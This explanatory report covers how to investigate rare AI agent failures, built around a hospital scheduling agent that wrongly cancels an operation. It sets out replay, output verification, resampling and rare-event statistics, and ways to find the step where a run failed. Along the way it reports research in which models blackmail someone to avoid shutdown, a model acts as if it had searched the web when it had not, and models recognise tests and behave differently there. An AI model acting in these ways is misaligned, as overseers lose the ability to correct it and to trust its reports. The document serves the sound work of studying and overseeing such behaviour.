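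Turning on a deterministic mode after an incident does not bring back the original output. New runs will match each other, but they may add numbers in a different order from the run that failed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) suggests an alternative that seems better suited to investigations. It found that on NVIDIA hardware, a later run can match the original bit for bit without slowing normal service. The operator has to record the chip model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. The method excludes software in which the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The hospital's provider would need to log a few extra fields and carefully reconstruct only the runs that somebody needs to examine.

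### How small differences grow in agents

If a chatbot writes "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York", its answer is still correct. In an agent, a change that small can lead to a different tool call, and the rest of the run depends on that call.

A longer rerun is less likely to match the original throughout. If each token independently has a 99.9% chance of matching, a 5,000-token run has about a 0.7% chance of matching in full (0.999^5,000).

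*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured where repeated runs of software-repair agents diverge. Pairs of runs on the same task always diverged within the first 1% of the run. For one model, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the default temperature and 56 at temperature zero. One pair at temperature zero wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning before diverging. One run then searched the code more broadly, found the right place for the change and solved the task, while the other failed.

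Differences in tool use matter more than differences in wording. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and arranging a meeting with its sender, for a total of 1,140 runs. The temperature was 1, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Where runs diverged, 60% first did so in the first two steps, and the first divergence came at step 2.2 on average. This is limited evidence that runs tend to diverge early, because even the tasks Yagubyan classed as hard took only about three tool calls on average.

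Across repeated runs, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the details passed to the tools scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Where a model chose its tools consistently, it completed 90.2% of runs correctly, compared with 61.2% where it did not. Variation in the details, such as the wording of a search, had no clear relation to success. In the hospital case, an investigator learns very little from a rerun that words its reply to the patient differently, but a rerun that calls "move" where the original called "cancel" differs at the step that matters.

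### Replay, step by step

Replay avoids most of this by controlling everything the record covers. The hospital should first check whether the record is good enough. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes an automatic test that rates the replay of each recorded decision as possible, degraded or impossible, and lists the missing evidence. Running the test before a failure occurs would show the hospital what its logs lack while it can still change what they record.

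The investigator starts by loading the same weights and software, on the same type of hardware if the match has to be exact. If the provider has deleted the weights, the investigator cannot replay the run. If it has only withdrawn the model from customers, as happened with a model in the Hugging Face case, the investigator needs the provider's cooperation.

Next, the investigator has to restore the context and everything else the agent could reach, including files, notes from earlier sessions and the starting state of any simulated service. Some of this is easy to overlook. For example, a program the agent calls may use its own random numbers, and it will behave differently unless the investigator restores its random number generator to the same state.

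Tool calls need the most care. The live booking system has changed since the incident, and calling it again could repeat the harm by cancelling another operation or sending the patient a second alarming text message. The investigator therefore disconnects the real tools and gives the agent the recorded results instead.

This works as long as the agent makes the calls it made before. If it asks for the surgeon's calendar when the original run asked for the patient's booking, the record holds no answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for such cases, and the safest rule is to stop. Supplying the next recorded result would give the agent an answer to a different question, and any later behaviour would be an artefact of the replay. *Proof of Execution* (2026) sets the limits of replay in advance by sorting everything a run depends on into calculations that always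 give the same result, outside information that the software can save, and outside influences that nobody captured. Replay covers only the first two. A successful replay shows that the record is consistent with itself, but the calendar may have changed since the original run.

An investigator can either force or reproduce the model's own tokens. Forcing them means feeding the recorded text through the model regardless of which tokens it would generate this time, so rounding differences cannot change the text. Reproducing them means having the model generate the text again with the original seed. This requires an exact numerical match, but it also tests whether the sampling software works. Forcing is more practical for most investigations.

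Forcing may not reproduce the original probabilities exactly. The investigator normally passes the whole text through the model at once, whereas the original run produced it one token at a time, and the two procedures may add numbers in a different order. When Qin and colleagues tested this change on the Gemma model, the results from the two procedures matched in at most 5 of 384 comparisons under SGLang's deterministic mode. The recomputed probabilities should still be close to the originals, so the difference matters mainly when two tokens were nearly tied.

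Finally, the investigator compares the replay with the record, and the result can depend on what they compare. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studied archived failures from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. Under a strict comparison, two ways of rebuilding the agent's state differed in 26 cases. A check of the final database found only four actual discrepancies, with one case unmeasured, but this looser check left out relationships in the data that could matter once a run continued. The hospital can compare database entries to confirm that the agent cancelled an operation, but it needs the full context to match if it wants to study how the agent reached that decision.

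### What a recorder does today

Several groups have built software that automates the recording and much of the replay. In the 2026 talk *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, Microsoft engineers Chawla and Koul used one such tool, Chronicle, to replay an agent workflow that had placed a wrong stock order. They then turned the recording into an automatic test that runs without calling the model.

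*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source "black-box recorder" for agents. The recorder captures an agent's calls to models and tools and saves each run as a folder of ordinary files, which the operator can seal with a digital signature. Its main replay mode runs the agent's program again, intercepts those calls, and returns the recorded responses from the model and from tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to software.

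By default, this mode stops with an error if the program makes a call that has no recorded response, or finishes without using a recorded model response. The operator must permit calls outside the record by category, listed here from least to most risky: reading data, changing data, and acting on the outside world. NovaFabric treats every unmatched MCP call as having unknown effects, so it blocks these calls unless the operator explicitly allows calls with unknown effects.

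The documentation labels each function by how finished it is.

| Function | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting a recorded run without executing anything | Works |
| Re-running the agent's program with recorded model outputs and MCP tool results | Works |
| Returning recorded results for other kinds of tool | Experimental |
| Replacing a recorded model output and re-running the program with it | Experimental |
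| A recording level that stores only metadata | Planned |
| Blocking network calls at the "air-gapped" recording level | Planned |

Until the planned items are built, NovaFabric stores full prompts and responses at every recording level, so a hospital that chose the "minimal" level would still be storing any diagnoses they contain. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but does not block them, so an investigator should run replays on an isolated machine. It saves some tool results only as hashes unless the operator chose a more detailed recording level, and a replay cannot use a hash in place of the result. An earlier paper evaluated the rest of the system, but nobody has yet evaluated the newer tool replay in the same way.

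NovaFabric does not claim to reproduce a hosted model exactly. Its "exact" mode runs nothing and only reports whether a run has the saved seeds and software details needed to repeat it. The main replay mode can show the hospital whether its scaffolding passed on the wrong booking number, but, like any replay of recorded outputs, it cannot show what made "cancel" likely.

### Checking which model produced an output

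A mismatch in a replay can have a harmless cause, such as rounding, but it can also mean that the provider ran something other than the model it named. Companies that serve open models sometimes compress the weights to save money, or make mistakes in the software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version, by rough measures of how the model called tools.

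Their method lets a third party check a recorded output without reproducing it exactly. The verifier needs a trusted copy of the model, the context, the output and the seed. It relies on the way most engines draw tokens in practice, which gives the same probabilities as the formula above. The engine generates a random number g_i for each token and picks the token with the highest value of

z_i + T × g_i.

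The verifier feeds the recorded text through the trusted copy, which gives the scores at every position, and uses the seed to regenerate the random numbers. It can then work out which token should have won each draw. If that token, w, differs from the recorded token, r, the verifier measures how far the recorded one fell short:

δ = (z_w + T × g_w) − (z_r + T × g_r).

Rounding should produce only occasional small values of δ, while a different model, temperature or seed produces more frequent or larger ones. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the range seen in honest runs.

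In the hospital's case, "move" scored 10 and "cancel" scored 2.4. At a temperature of 1, the software could choose "cancel" only if its random number exceeded that of "move" by at least 7.6. If the seed produced such numbers, the sampling software worked correctly and the patient was unlucky. If the seed produced numbers that should have led to "move", then the provider ran a different model or different settings, the software had a fault, or somebody altered the record. Without the seed, the investigator could say only that "cancel" was improbable but possible.

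In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched between the provider and the verifier. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished the original weights from a compressed 4-bit version almost perfectly. Smaller changes are harder to detect because they often leave more than 95% of the tokens the same. The verifier may then need several thousand tokens, and one short run by the hospital's agent might not produce enough. When honest providers used a mixture of hardware, the standard version of the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of the three models. It could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

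Providers could make the check more sensitive by saving a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal vectors with each output. With this fingerprint, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit version. But a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it and save a valid fingerprint, so the check on the random draws is still necessary.

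Later work extends this. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* uses rounding as evidence. Once an exact match is possible, the last digits can help identify the hardware and software that produced an output. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a GPU's matrix arithmetic on an ordinary processor, which could help an auditor who lacks the right chip. *IMMACULATE* (2026) suits closed services. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, then asks the provider to prove how closely the responses follow the model it claims to run. This evidence builds up over many requests, so it can expose a provider that habitually substitutes a cheaper model, but it cannot show what happened in a single past conversation.

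A full cryptographic proof could in principle settle that without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, or about three days for a 100-token reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the computation. It also notes that a proof ties an output to particular weights, not to a product name, so someone independent still has to keep a register of which weights each name referred to at the time. That register would supply part of the "model version attestation" that Dehghantanha and Homayoun found missing.

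### What an exact repetition leaves open

Suppose the provider replays the run correctly and the agent cancels the operation again. Repeating the replay 100 times will produce 100 cancellations, although the agent fails only once in 2,000 requests. Every repetition uses the same random numbers, so together they count as one observation. To estimate the failure rate, the provider needs to resample with new random numbers.

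Replaying the run with the tokens forced lets the investigator see the probability of every word the agent wrote, along with the most likely alternatives. In the example above, the improbable draw came at the name of the tool, but it can come much earlier. The agent might have written in its chain of thought that the patient "no longer wants the operation on the 14th", and after that sentence "cancel" could have had a probability of 99%. An investigator who looked only at the tool call would see only that the model was almost certain to cancel. Reading back through the probabilities could lead them to "no longer wants", which the model had only a small chance of writing.

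Finding that phrase does not explain why the model gave it any probability. The internal vectors at that point are also available, exactly or almost exactly, but an investigator cannot read a reason from them directly. One run also does not show whether the phrase caused the damage. The agent may write it in one request out of fifty and still move almost all of those bookings. The investigator can find this out only by resampling from that point.

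## Measuring how often the failure recurs

Suppose the hospital's clerk sends the patient's message to the agent 20 times, and the agent moves the booking correctly every time. An incident report might record this as "could not reproduce". The rarer the failure is, the less the hospital can conclude from those 20 attempts.

### What 20 successes show

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

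1 − (1 − p)^n.

At a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, 20 runs have about a 1% chance of showing the failure. The hospital would need about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance.

The formula also shows which failure rates can be ruled out when every run succeeds. At 95% confidence, n successes in a row rule out any rate that would give such a streak less than a 5% chance. The highest rate not ruled out, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

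| Runs | Chance of at least one failure if the rate is 1 in 2,000 | Highest rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 14% |
| 100 | 5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 0.15% |
| 6,000 | 95% | 0.05% |

Twenty successful reruns rule out only failure rates above about 14%. An agent that failed 10% of the time would wrongly cancel 4,000 of the hospital's operations a month, yet it would pass 20 reruns in a row about one time in eight. These figures assume that the runs are independent. Since server load can change the output, the hospital should spread its runs over busy and quiet times.

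Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a single run can miss many failures. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

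### One context or all requests

The failure rate of 1 in 2,000 is an average over all the hospital's rescheduling requests, and it shows how many patients are at risk. The rate in the patient's exact context may be far higher or lower.

Resampling her context measures only the failure rate for that context. To estimate the average failure rate, the hospital should draw 10,000 requests at random from its logs and run each once. Running 100 requests 100 times each produces the same number of results, but the estimate will be much less precise if a few unusual messages cause most of the failures.

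Those unusual messages will also be over-represented among the complaints. Suppose that one message in 1,000 contains a confusing phrase that makes the agent cancel wrongly 25% of the time, while the rate for all other messages is about 1 in 4,000. Out of 40,000 messages a month, 40 contain the phrase and cause 10 wrong cancellations. The other 39,960 cause another 10. The average is still 1 in 2,000, but half the complaints come from 0.1% of the messages.

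If the hospital picks a complaint at random and resamples its context, the expected failure rate is about 12.5%, or 250 times the average. In general, if p varies from one context to another, the expected rate for a context that has already failed once is

E[p²] / E[p],

where E means the average over all requests. This equals the ordinary average only when every context has the same rate. The more the rates vary, the more an incident exaggerates the risk to everyone else. An investigator who resampled only the contexts of reported incidents could conclude that the agent was close to unusable.

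In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared predictions based on random conversations with predictions based on prompts collected because they had caused earlier failures. They took random ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and generated a new reply with a model that OpenAI was about to release. They used the results to predict whether each of a list of misbehaviours would become more or less common. For misbehaviours whose rate later changed by at least half, these predictions were right 92% of the time. Predictions from the collected prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The study forecast a new model's behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about incidents, but measuring how often a failure recurs with prompts chosen because they caused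 failures has the same selection problem.

A rate for one context may not apply even to a reworded version of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the Phi-4 model's estimated rate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. If the hospital finds a rate of 1 in 2,000 for the patient's message, it should also try paraphrases before deciding she was just unlucky.

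### Setting up the measurement

The hospital needs a definition of the failure that a person or a program can apply consistently to every run. For example, "The patient asked to move an operation, and at the end of the run the database shows it as cancelled with no new date" can be checked automatically, while "The agent mishandled the request" is too vague. The hospital must also decide in advance how to count awkward cases, such as a run in which the agent cancels the operation and then books it again.

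Searching transcripts for particular words is quick but can miss cases. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find out whether refusals were lowering an agent's scores on cybersecurity tasks. The search found a few refusals, but the models refused in too many different ways for a list of words to catch them all.

The next step is to resample from the saved context with the original model, settings and tools. A mismatch in any of these can badly distort the result. In the OpenAI study, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of the error to differences between their resampling software and the live service.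 If the two had matched, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

They learned this by resampling GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, where they already knew the true rate. The hospital can run the same check on a random sample of old requests. If its test setup reproduces the agent's usual rates of moves, questions and cancellations, the hospital has some reason to trust the setup on the incident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the grader and the test environment before blaming the agent, because an outdated test file or a missing permission can make a correct action look like a failure.

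Resampling one decision is simple, but continuing the run requires tool results that the record may not contain. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate those results on about 120,000 runs of a coding agent that OpenAI's staff use. When the simulator had little information, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services.

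Once the hospital has a baseline rate, it can test possible causes by changing one thing at a time. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps everything before a decision the same, edits only the model's context at that point, and compares samples from the two versions. Results from rerunning the whole task with the edit would be harder to interpret, because the runs would also diverge for unrelated reasons. The hospital might remove only one sentence from the patient's message, or change only the temperature.

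Every estimated rate needs a confidence interval. If 10,000 resamples produce 5 cancellations, the estimate is 1 in 2,000, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 860. Comparisons are even less certain. If the hospital removes a sentence and gets 1 cancellation in 10,000 instead of 5, that is only weak evidence that the sentence was the cause. Even if the sentence made no difference, six cancellations would split at least that unevenly between the two sets about 22% of the time. The same uncertainty makes it hard to show that a fix works.

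### Grading errors and recognised tests

Code can score the hospital's runs by checking the database. Many failures, such as misleading advice, have no such check, so investigators use another language model as a grader. When failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can give a badly wrong rate. Suppose a grader catches every real failure but also flags 0.5% of correct runs. In 10,000 runs with 5 real failures, it will flag about 55, so the measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate.

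People can fix this by reading the 55 flagged runs. Failures that the grader missed are harder to find, because they are scattered among thousands of correct runs. If someone reads 1,000 unflagged runs and finds nothing wrong, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is six times the rate the hospital is trying to measure. A better check is to give the grader known failures and count how many it catches. Graders are also weaker at judging what kind of failure occurred. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that the best of four automated judges reached 0.76 agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

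A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. A hospital that reconstructs the incident with a patient called "Jane Test" and an empty calendar might see unusually careful behaviour and so underestimate the failure rate. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of runs from every type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), 1.2% to 26.8% of runs contained reasoning which stated that the model was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

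On these measures, conversations resampled from real contexts came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. This is a strong practical reason to save exact contexts, because a hand-built imitation of the incident may contain everything the investigator thinks is relevant and still look like a test to the model.

### Rates too low to count

Counting rare failures directly takes many runs. Measuring a rate of 1 in a million to within a factor of two takes several million. If the failure depends on a single token, investigators can read that token's probability from the model without sampling. In the earlier example, "cancel" had a probability of 0.049% at the point where the agent named a tool. Investigators can also multiply token probabilities to get the chance of one exact sentence, but this leaves out every other wording that would do the same damage.

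Importance sampling is a more general method. The investigator samples from an altered model that fails often, then reduces the weight of each failure to correct for the alteration. Suppose an altered version of the hospital's agent picks "cancel" 10% of the time, while the original picks it 0.05% of the time. Each cancellation counts as 0.05/10, or 0.005 of a failure. In 1,000 samples the altered agent cancels about 100 times, which adds up to 0.5 failures, and 0.5/1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.05%. The original agent would probably have produced no cancellations in 1,000 samples.

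In general, if the altered model q produces outputs x₁ to x_k and the original model is p, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding a vector to the model's internal calculations that pushed it towards harmful answers. To keep each altered model close to the original, they could also blend the two models' probabilities, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and about 500 samples were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000.

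The method needs the model's weights, so the hospital would have to ask its provider to run it. The tests also covered only single replies from small models that did not reason in writing first. The altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. For example, it might cancel because it misreads "move", while the original sometimes cancels because it confuses two patients with the same surname. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that failures the altered model rarely produces get enormous weights in the estimate, so a single one can dominate it, and the estimate is usually too low if none appears.

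*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model rather than an altered one. The method pauses at intervals to move more of the sampling budget to the partial outputs that look most likely to end in failure, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

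### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

These methods estimate the rate for requests the investigator already has. Before the hospital extends its agent to more patients, it may want to know how badly the agent could handle messages that nobody has sent yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to estimate this from a much smaller test.

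They first estimate the failure rate p for each test request. This gives more information than a pass or fail, because a request with a rate of 1 in 1,000 is closer to trouble than one with a rate of 1 in a billion, even if both pass. They then convert each rate to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores will follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity:

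ln(1/n) = aψ_n + b.

Here ψ_n is the score that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 messages, with these invented results. The worst 1% have failure rates above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst 0.1% have rates above 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). Going from the worst message in 100 to the worst in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent from 4 to 3, which multiplies it by 0.75. On a straight line, every further tenfold step does the same, so the size falls to 2.25 for the worst message in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000. The worst message in 100,000 should therefore have a failure rate of about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%.

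The fitted line can also be used to estimate the chance that at least one of n different requests fails when the agent handles each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

This is the earlier formula with a separate rate for each request. The total can be high even if no single request has a high rate.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

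Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this took little computation. In a smaller test that counted sampled answers containing a key ingredient or term, the average error was about 1.5-fold. The forecasts depend on new requests coming from the same distribution as the test requests, and on the test being large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The study did not check forecasts more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Each line was fitted to only ten points, so one unusual message could change the result considerably.

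Later work supports the general approach but shows that its estimates depend heavily on which requests are tested. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to reliably predict the worst rates in the other 70%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts. A hospital that tested its agent on neatly written messages from staff could therefore get a very misleading forecast for messages that patients type on their phones.

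Resampling real traffic is the most direct way to get the distribution right. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Across 60 predictions, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, though, the predictions were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed. Resampling was more useful for the categories that did change.

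Outsiders can try to estimate how often a failure recurs from public conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own recent data. Even in private data, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million, so investigators will usually have to start from the one case they know about.

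### Finding the step where failure became likely

A failure rate for the whole run doesn't show where the run went wrong. In the hospital's case, the suspicious point was a sentence in the chain of thought saying that the patient "no longer wants the operation on the 14th". The hospital can test it by resampling from several points in the transcript and counting how often the agent goes on to cancel. The results might look like this:

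| Last thing kept from the original run | Cancellations in 100 new runs |
|---|---|
| The patient's message | 0 |
| The booking record | 0 |
| "The 14th is a problem for her" | 2 |
| "She no longer wants the operation on the 14th" | 98 |

By the rule of three, zero cancellations in 100 runs is consistent with a rate of up to 3%, which is precise enough here because the hospital is looking for a large jump. If the agent cancels in 0.05% of runs from the full context, and in 98% of runs after writing this sentence, then it can write the sentence in at most about 1 run in 1,960, and this one misreading may account for almost all the risk.

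Resampling 100 times after each of 60 sentences takes 6,000 runs. The hospital could save money by testing every tenth sentence first, then testing the sentences in between wherever the failure rate rises.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They collected 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. They measured a sentence's influence by comparing outcomes when it was present with outcomes when the model wrote something different in its place.

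When a sentence was removed, the model often wrote the same idea again later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea was gone from the rest of the run, and counted the attempts. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. An investigator who had only read the transcripts might well have blamed the blackmail on the dramatic sentences about survival.

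The study also argues against writing the replacement by hand. When the researchers inserted sentences they had written themselves or taken from other transcripts, the models often ignored them and the rate of blackmail changed little. Replacements that the model itself generated at that point had larger and more consistent effects. So the hospital should have its agent generate many alternatives to "no longer wants", group them by meaning, and see which groups lead to a cancellation.

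The failure may not occur at a single step. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They picked chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it, then gave the same model longer and longer portions of them without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually as the portions got longer. If the hospital's table had shown 5, 20, 45 and 70 cancellations, choosing any single step as the point of failure would be partly arbitrary.

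### How well automatic methods find the step

Resampling every step of a long run is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find the decisive step by reading the transcript. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the first widely used test, Who&When, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The correct answer is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best method for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

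Three human experts also found the task hard. They spent more than 84 hours on the annotations and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before discussing them. They judged what a correction would have done without running it, so the answers treated as correct are opinions.

AgentRx, a diagnostic tool from Microsoft, gives the model more evidence (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). It generates rules from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policy and the run so far, then checks each step against them. For example, when a shopping agent reports that a shop has 11 T-shirt options, AgentRx counts them again in the data the agent received. A language model then reads the list of broken rules and picks the first failure from which the agent never recovered.

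The first release had 115 annotated failures, and Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reported an improvement of 23.6 percentage points in locating the step. The current version has 170 failures. The table compares its best results for naming the exact step with those of a language model without the added evidence.

| Type of run | Median steps | Model alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
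| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Open-ended web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

AgentRx scores high on cloud incidents in large part because they are short, with only about three steps to choose from. On the long web and file tasks, it is still wrong nearly two times in three. Barke and colleagues describe one run in which an agent proceeded as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx identified the cause as a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, but that block resulted from the original mistake.

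Scores on Who&When have also risen. *StepFinder* (2026) trained a small specialised model that beat general language models at finding the faulty step, and scored more than three times as high as one of them on the harder, hand-built systems. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step, and improved on the previous best results by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the benchmark's two parts. Its method uses a model to judge whether a correction would have worked, without running the correction.

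In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object to this kind of evidence. They argue that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure should either restore the run to an earlier point, change only the history the agent sees, and let it continue, or use a method that has been validated this way. They also want investigators to measure how accurately they restored the run. None of the existing methods they discuss reports this.

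A larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, creates its failures deliberately to avoid relying on opinion. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known decisive step, although planted errors may be easier to find than those an agent makes by itself.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replaced the annotations with a practical test. They cite Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined. In Canale and Soulis's test, a model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It then repeats the process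 with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

The placebo is important because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the software restored a random step and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without that comparison, an investigator could change something irrelevant, see the agent succeed and believe they had found the cause.

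The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired. In one case, most models corrected an email, and the agent then succeeded in all or nearly all of its attempts. Another model instead changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five attempts, although it succeeded in three of five with its original action.

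A diagnosis from one of these models is also hard to reproduce. When Canale and Soulis asked the same model twice about the same failures, it named the same step only 74% of the time. A successful repair doesn't necessarily show where the original mistake was, since an agent may be able to undo an early error with a good action later.

The benchmark leaves out failures as rare as the hospital's. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and a failure that occurs in 1 of 2,000 attempts would almost never qualify. The hospital could still ask a model, preferably more than once, to suggest a few suspicious steps, and then resample before and after each. If the rate of cancellations doesn't clearly change at any of them, the hospital should follow the advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and record the cause as unresolved.

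## Interviewing the people involved and questioning the model

Resampling can show the hospital which step made a cancellation likely, but the hospital has to ask the people involved what the patient meant by her message and why somebody reworded the agent's instructions a week earlier. It can also question the model, although the model's answers need much more checking.

### The callback in aviation

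The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary, confidential reports of incidents and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in American aviation. NASA has run it since 1976. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

If a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is unclear, a safety analyst may telephone the person who filed it, which is known as a callback. According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and some reports are then selected for detailed study. During that study, the analyst may call the reporter to clarify what they wrote, and adds the answers to the final record. ASRS analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they know which details to ask about.

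The reporter's name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of submission, removes all other identifying details and destroys the original report. Only the de-identified version goes into the public database. A NASA flow chart puts the call to the reporter before de-identification. The call has to come first because nobody can call the reporter once the strip has gone back, even if a later report raises a new question about the same event.

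A phone call can add details that a written report leaves out. In December 1974, in the accident that led to ASRS, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and misread a chart. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place but had reported it only within their own company. In a written report of such a near miss, a crew might say only that they "misunderstood the clearance". An analyst who called them could ask what words the controller used, what the chart appeared to show and what they expected to happen next.

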